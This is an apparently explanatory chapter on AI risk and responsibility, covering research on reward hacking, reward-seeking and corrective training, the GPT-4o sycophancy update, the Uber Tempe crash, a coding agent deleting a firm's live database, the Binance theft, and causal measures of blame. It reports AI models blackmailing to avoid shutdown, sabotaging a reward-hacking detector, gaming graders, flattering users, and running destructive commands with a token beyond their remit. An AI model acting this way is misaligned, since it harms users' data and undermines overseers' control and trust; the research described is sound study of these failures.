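The dental company's agent earned points only for finished tasks, so the obvious risk was that it would learn to finish them destructively. A less obvious risk is that a model that learns to cheat at its tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways, as MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

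MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same time its scores on separate tests of misalignment got worse. When the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks remained.

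The most surprising remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The result resembles the one with the computer security class, where the same act had different effects depending on whether it broke anyone's trust. The remedy would be a poor one for a designer who also wants working code, and later research suggests it can leave some bad behaviour behind. The experiment also doesn't show how often cheating spreads in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where they worked.

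### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what would earn reward and act accordingly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A simple program that steers a game boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a test, but holds back because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves as the designers intended, so they can't tell from its behaviour that anything is wrong.

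*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the difference. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact, because a model told about the grader in a prompt might disbelieve the claim or recognise a test.

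In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described the preferences of only one party. The results were hard to interpret because a model that had read that the grader liked a certain style of code might adopt it after inferring that users liked it too. They therefore described two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted one thing and the company's leadership the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies do what the grader wants, the model is probably reward-seeking.

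To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. None of the versions had received safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

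| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version gave the most honest results of the four cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and the least honest when it did not. Testers who checked it only in the first case would have thought it very reliable. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

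Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the increase was clear only on some tasks. Its preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing invented documents.

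Models that had learned to cheat showed the same tendency. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to tamper with the tests of its code. On short tasks, reversing the grader's supposed preference changed this model's style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points in the version that had learned to cheat, compared with 2 in the original.

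The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from a single run of one company's model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, or the method may not transfer well to other models. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the method working and warn that a null result can be hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning seems able to cause reward-seeking, but how often it does so is not yet known.

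### Why some habits spread in training

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if attempts that show it earn more reward than those that don't. Suppose an agent reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and these attempts earn 20% more reward than the rest. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of this reasoning by the ratio of the rewards, 1.2. After 20 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the agent reasons about its grader in 81% of its attempts.

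The model might also learn a trick that earns 50% more reward but works on only one kind of task. If all 20 rounds use that task, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of about 3,300, compared with 38 for reasoning about the grader, which helps with every task. If the rounds are spread over 20 different tasks, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of only 1.5, while reasoning about the grader still gains a factor of 38. For the same amount of training, varied tasks therefore favour the general habit.

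Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can take over even when it is very rare at first, if the tasks are varied enough.

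Designers usually have good reasons to train a model on many kinds of task, since variety makes the model more useful and less likely to depend on one narrow trick. But if the prediction is right, variety also makes the model more likely to learn to please graders in general. Designers would then need to make sure that the rewards are sound, because a wider mix of tasks can't make up for bad rewards.

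### Training a fault away

Developers who discover bad behaviour can try to correct it with more training. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, when placed in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated what caused the behaviour and how to fix it.

They considered three explanations: the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools, so the model had not learned how to behave as an agent. It seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude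 Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training data, using three tests that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
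| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times its size, even though the user faced the dilemma in those chats and the model only gave advice. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

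In one experiment, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on cases that resemble a test can also make the test useless as a guide to how the model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training instead.

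Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow examples have narrow effects, but they were more optimistic about how widely the better methods work. Their experiments used older and smaller models and a limited set of tests, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks reward cheating. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates the company's actual failures.

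Results from outside Anthropic are also mixed. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding good traits, such as truthfulness, in some realistic situations improved a model's behaviour in other situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, found the same effect in one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but a much weaker effect in others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Designers can reasonably hope that corrective training will carry over to new situations, but they have to test this on situations that weren't in the training.

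### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that included a change to the rewards used in training. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy.

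OpenAI explained the causes a week later in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

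OpenAI had tested the update before release. The new model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the user trial, much like the new reward, was unlikely to reveal flattery because it measured whether people liked the model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Unlike the Challenger engineers, they had not identified a specific danger. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, but its account doesn't name the people who made it.

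By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about another day. It could do this because the model ran on its own servers and the old version still existed. A developer that had published the model's weights could not have recalled the copies. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when metrics look good, and would add tests for sycophancy.

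### What designers could have foreseen

Porter and colleagues treat foresight as one condition for moral responsibility, and the dates of the research give some idea of what designers could have known.

OpenAI could have foreseen the flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had shown eighteen months earlier that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can encourage sycophancy. OpenAI had also already published rules telling its models not to be sycophantic. Its designers could not have calculated how strongly the thumbs-up reward would act alongside the other changes, but they knew enough to test for sycophancy.

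Reward hacking was known much earlier. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the boat that Meinke mentions, which scored about 20% more than human players despite catching fire and not finishing the race. The designers of the dental company's agent could therefore have known about the risk.

Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their results found emergent misalignment highly unexpected. A designer who fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2024 therefore had no good reason to fear that it would praise the enslavement of humanity. That excuse became much weaker when the results came out in February 2025. The results also gave some warning of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found that November, although before then nobody had shown cheating on tests spreading to sabotage in realistic training.

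The gap in Claude 4's safety training is a harder case. Anthropic knew that its safety data consisted mostly of chats and that people would use the models as agents, but such data had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting. The company discovered the problem because Claude 4 was the first model family it checked for misalignment during training. It could probably have foreseen that agents needed their own safety training, but not that the gap would lead to blackmail.

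Reward-seeking was predicted years before anyone measured it. Højmark and colleagues cite arguments from 2022 and 2023 that reinforcement learning would push models towards it. A theoretical argument gives designers a reason to look for a problem, but a weaker reason to abandon a method that works. Since July 2026, a developer that trains models in a similar way to o3 has also had a measurement of reward-seeking to consider, although the result for Olmo makes it less certain that the developer's own model will be affected.

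O'Brien and colleagues expected that training on false information about dangerous biology would further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Instead, it often improved their scores, perhaps because the false texts still made the models more familiar with biological concepts. The experiment showed this before anyone had relied on the method. Designers who can't predict a new setting's effect from published research can often run a similar experiment on a small model.

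Developers also have information that outsiders lack. Only people with access to OpenAI's saved versions of o3 could have compared them, and a company may know about a fault long before it publishes anything. An operator usually gets only the finished model and whatever the developer chooses to say about its training.

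## How permissions, safeguards and supervision change the risk in use

An operator decides what a model can access, which of its actions need approval and who monitors it, though not how the developer trained it. These choices can make the same model harmless in one company and dangerous in another. Suppose two dental software companies run the same agent, and in both it wrongly classifies a folder of patient records as unneeded. In the first company, the agent can only suggest deletions, and an engineer rejects the suggestion. In the second, the agent can delete anything itself and nobody has made a backup, so the records are lost.

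### A simple model of expected loss

An operator can estimate what its agent's mistakes will cost in an average year:

expected yearly loss = *N* × *u* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

- *N* is the number of tasks the agent does in a year.
- *u* is the chance that it takes an unsafe action during a task.
- *d* is the chance that a safeguard or a person stops that action in time.
- *L* is the average loss from an unsafe action that nothing stops.

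Take some invented figures. An agent does 100,000 tasks a year and takes an unsafe action in one of every 10,000, so there are ten unsafe actions. Reviewers stop nine of them, and the tenth costs $50,000. The operator can then change the review, the permissions or both:

| Review | Permissions | *d* | *L* | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Broad | 0.9 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| No | Broad | 0 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
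| Yes | Narrow | 0.9 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| No | Narrow | 0 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The agent is equally reliable in all four rows, but the expected loss varies a hundredfold. An operator that finds review too slow could drop it and be no worse off than at the start, as long as it narrowed the permissions first.

The operator rarely knows *u*. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester who runs 10,000 tasks still has a 37% chance of seeing no unsafe action. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tasks without an unsafe action, and that confidence applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

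The formula can also mislead when failures are correlated. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of unsafe actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same misleading screen, they may miss the same actions, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Unsafe actions can also cluster. An agent that misreads one folder labelled "old" will probably misread the next forty, so an average of ten unsafe actions a year might mean a hundred in one night, once a decade. If reviewers still stopped 90% of them, the other ten would cost the company $500,000 that night. The average loss is still $50,000 a year, but a small company that could pay that every year might not survive losing $500,000 at once.

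Rare, very large losses are even harder to account for. Suppose that one in every thousand unsafe actions that get through costs $50 million. If one action gets through each year, this adds $50,000 to the expected yearly loss, doubling it. An operator who estimated *L* from experience would almost certainly leave it out, because the chance of seeing such a loss in ten years is only about 1%. The average is also a poor guide to a loss that would end the business, since no good years would follow to make up for it.

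### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it, and her job was to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

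| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that will not enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
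| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software detected her in time but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for them, and the drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

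Uber chose the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software paused to check the danger and give the driver time to act, but it didn't alert the driver during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gently, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe. In the formula, Uber had given up a way to reduce *L* as well as a way to raise *d*.

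Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system had priority.

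That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. On either account, if a hazard appeared at a random moment, there was roughly a one in three chance that she would be looking away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

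Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, along with a tablet that made recording easier. This change let Uber run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video, even though Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones in the eleven months to February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video.

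Engineers limited the car's automatic braking because they assumed the driver would step in, while managers made the driver's job harder. Uber had no safety division, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

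Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but didn't explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. The prosecutor in her case said she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

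Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, set out what each party to the Uber crash was supposed to do and how the law was applied. They list Uber's liability as "not tested" for the disabled braking, the limited monitoring of drivers and the lack of a safety culture. They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to find out how civil law applies to such accidents. The safety driver took the criminal blame, and no court weighed Uber's share of the responsibility, whereas a Florida jury later weighed Tesla's after a different fatal crash.

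### How well people supervise automation

Vasquez broke a clear rule, but careful people also find it difficult to monitor an automated system for failures. After reviewing the research, the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at this. Researchers use the term automation complacency for paying too little attention to a system that usually works, and they have seen it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. It tends to be worse when the system rarely fails and when the supervisor's task is complex.

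This means that *u* and *d* in the formula are not independent. Suppose the developer in the invented example halves the rate of unsafe actions to 1 in 20,000. The reviewers now see fewer mistakes, become less alert and stop only 80% of unsafe actions instead of 90%. The expected loss is still $50,000 a year, even though the operator has paid for a better model.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated the effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel while also watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system's reliability stayed constant noticed far fewer failures than those whose system's reliability varied. When participants only had to monitor the engines, they did very well with both kinds of system. This suggests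 that competing tasks are a large part of the problem, so the engineer at the dental company may have been more likely to miss the agent's failures while answering calls.

Briefly doing a task by hand can help people notice when its automation fails. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had some participants take over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, these participants noticed significantly more of its failures than those who had never done the task by hand.

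Both experiments used short sessions in which the automation failed often. Someone who supervises an agent for months, when only one task in 10,000 involves an unsafe action, has a harder job, so the results may well overstate how much such a supervisor would notice. Reading an agent's proposed commands also differs from watching a dial, because the reviewer has to understand what a command will do.

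When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A camera now sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers had to take a break after two hours and could drive at most four hours per shift. The NTSB thought the second person and the camera began to address the problem, but it didn't measure how much they helped.

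Another approach is to give the reviewer fewer tasks to check. In the invented company, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 100,000 tasks works for 833 hours a year and sees ten unsafe actions. Suppose the system instead requires approval only before the 1,000 tasks that involve an irreversible action, and these tasks include eight of the ten unsafe actions. The reviewer can now spend five minutes on each task, finish in 83 hours, and see an unsafe action once in 125 tasks rather than once in 10,000. The other two unsafe actions go ahead, but the company can undo them. This works only if someone has correctly identified the irreversible actions and made sure the agent can't take them without approval.

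### Coding agents that deleted live data

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage their bookings and customers. A coding agent deleted its live database in April 2026, on the 24th according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion soon afterwards in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

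The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before they reach customers. It ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud supplier. This required a token, a string of characters that works like a password, which the agent found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to contain the live data. One command deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway stored on it.

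The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Four organisations had made decisions that contributed to the loss:

| Organisation | Role | What it had decided |
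|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Operator | Kept the token in a file the agent could read; had no recent backup outside the volume that it could restore itself |
| Cursor | Maker of the coding tool | Relied partly on written instructions to stop the agent running destructive commands; advertised further guardrails |
| Anthropic | Developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained and released a model that, in this case, acted on a guess instead of asking |
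| Railway | Cloud supplier | Gave the token power to delete volumes; carried out the deletion without confirmation; kept backups on the same volume |

Less is known about the decisions at Cursor and Anthropic than about the others. Several days later, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell which training choices made the model more likely to guess.

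Crane asked the agent for an explanation and received what he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action that is wrong. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about git, a program for managing versions of code, and didn't mention storage volumes.

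The command and the permissions are better evidence, and they mostly support Crane's view, reported in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups) in 9 seconds*, that the surrounding systems mattered more than the model's decision. If the token had worked only for its original purpose, managing web domains, the same bad guess would have produced an error message. Crane says he did not know the token could do more and would not have stored it if he had. He was not a neutral witness, since he had customers to answer to and had already contacted lawyers. But Railway's account supports part of his complaint. Until that week, a volume deleted through its website could be restored for 48 hours, while one deleted by a program was gone at once.

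Railway had already built a safeguard against hasty deletion, a 48-hour delay, but only on the route that people normally used. It has since added the delay to the other route and said that it would reconsider how much its tokens allow. Abdelwahab's post for Railway about the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a "new reality" in which people hand control of everything to their agents. That is a fair criticism of operators, though Crane points out that Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its service.

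By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. It says it keeps separate backups in case of disasters such as a fire at a data centre. The final loss was much smaller than it looked when Crane wrote his post, because of a safeguard he didn't know about.

Crane concludes that a system prompt is only advice, and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits. In the formula, written instructions may lower *u*, while a token with narrower permissions lowers *L* even when the model ignores its instructions. But software meant to enforce a limit can also fail, even when the user has been cautious. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, and the user lost files. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should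 have prevented the agent from changing anything until the user approved.

### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

Operators also have to consider people who want their AI systems to misbehave. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. This was an incident but not an accident, because the thieves intended the harm. Binance traced the theft to a months-long campaign. According to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026), the attackers used a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by the end of the month. It also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral,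 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*).

Commentators disagree about what part AI played. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames the staff in its headline for "vibe coding", which means letting an AI system write software without checking its work closely. Eric Schiffer, whom Fox Business describes as a cybersecurity expert, saw the theft as the start of a "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*).

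Binance's account suggests a narrower conclusion than either, which is that the main novelty was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tools. Fake job interviews and tampered downloads are old methods. Schiffer may be right about the future, but he was speaking before Binance published its findings. Blaming "vibe coding" puts the fault on individual engineers, when someone at Binance must also have decided what the tools could access. Binance also has a reason to emphasise how elaborate the attack was, since a long and clever campaign is less embarrassing than careless permissions.

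To settle the dispute, it would help to know what the AI tools could do without anyone's approval, and whether an attacker with an engineer's stolen password could have done the same. If the password would have been enough, the tools made little difference. If the tools had wider access than the engineers who used them, or acted on instructions that an engineer would have questioned, Binance's decision to connect them created a new hazard.

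The figure of 1 in 10,000 for *u* is based on requests arriving more or less at random, but an attacker can keep trying requests until one works and then reuse it. Halving *u* may only double the time the attacker needs to find one. Narrow permissions protect better against attackers because they limit the loss no matter who gives the instructions.

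## How an accident is traced to the decisions behind it

Whether Binance's AI tools caused the theft depends partly on what the attackers could have done without them. Investigators have to ask the same kind of question about every decision that might have contributed to an accident, and they have several methods for answering it.

### The but-for test

The simplest method is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the decision. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The dental clinic would still have its records if the operations manager had not paused the backups, so pausing them was a cause. By the same test, the agent's deletion rights and the engineer's request were also causes. The test often identifies many causes, and it doesn't rank them.

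The but-for test can also miss a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. In overdetermination, two causes take effect and either would have been enough, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a dry forest. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that the test fails in both situations, because changing either cause alone leaves the outcome the same.

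Both situations can easily arise with AI systems, which often have several safeguards. Suppose an agent learned in training to send files to outside services whenever this speeds up its work. The company using it has a filter that blocks emails containing customer records, and it normally sets the agent's permissions so that it can't upload files to other websites. One evening customer records end up on a stranger's server. Three things had gone wrong:

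- A: training had left the agent with the habit.
- B: the filter was off.
- C: the permissions were too broad.

The leak needed A (the habit) and at least one of B (the filter being off) and C (the permissions). A passes the but-for test because the records would not have leaked without the habit. B fails because the agent could still have uploaded the records with the filter on, and C fails because the agent could still have emailed them. The people in charge of the filter and the people in charge of the permissions can therefore each truthfully say that the records would have leaked anyway.

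### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a better test in 2001. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in 2015. An investigator first lists the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. In the 2015 version, an event is then an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened without the event, if the investigator holds some other facts fixed as they actually were.
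3. The event includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, then "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

The second condition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. The investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fixed, if Suzy doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

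Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object that this means imagining an accurate throw that misses, which nobody could have chosen. They would hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They compare the case with two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Even if one bullet arrives first, we would hold both responsible. That seems right as a judgement of the assassins, but an investigator who wants to know how the victim died still has to find out which bullet killed him.

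For the leak, the answer depends on the agent's logs. If they show that it uploaded the records and never emailed them, the investigator can hold the absence of an email fixed. The permissions are then a cause and the filter is not. If the agent sent the records both ways, the answer depends on the version of the definition. The earlier versions allow the investigator to suppose that the permissions had been narrow, so B and C each count as a cause. Under the 2015 version, each is only part of a single joint cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that one definition is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

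### Measuring each factor's share

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number to the original definition:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

A decision's degree of responsibility for a harm is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the decision made the difference between harm and no harm. A decision that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

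Changing the habit alone would have prevented the leak, so A has a degree of 1. The filter would have prevented it only if the permissions had also been narrow. That is one additional change, so B and C each have a degree of 1/2. These degrees assume that the investigator doesn't know which way the records left.

The Shapley value divides responsibility differently. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing out the gains when people work together. To apply it to the leak, imagine adding the three factors one at a time and noting which one makes the leak happen. There are six possible orders:

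| Order | Factor that makes the leak happen |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the leak in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each.

The two measures differ because they answer different questions. Chockler and Halpern's measure is about how close a decision came to settling the outcome alone, so several decisions can each score 1, and the scores in the leak add up to 2. Shapley shares always divide up a single whole. The difference is clearer if the conditions for the leak change while A, B and C all still happen:

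| What the leak requires | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A, and either B or C | A 1; B and C 1/2 each | A 2/3; B and C 1/6 each |
| All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Any one of the three | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

The Shapley shares are a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm. They are the same whether the leak requires all three factors, in which case any of the people involved could have prevented it alone, or just one, in which case none of them could. If a leak required seven decisions instead of three, each share would fall from 1/3 to 1/7, although every decision-maker could still have stopped it. A company could therefore reduce its share by splitting the work among more suppliers.

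Baier and colleagues describe a different weakness in Chockler and Halpern's measure, which depends only on the fewest other changes needed for a person's action to have made the difference. Suppose a security chief could have contained the leak with help from either of two engineers, but none of the three acted. Each of them needed one other person, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though nobody could have contained the leak without the chief. The Shapley value seems better in this case, because it gives the chief 2/3 and the engineers 1/6 each.

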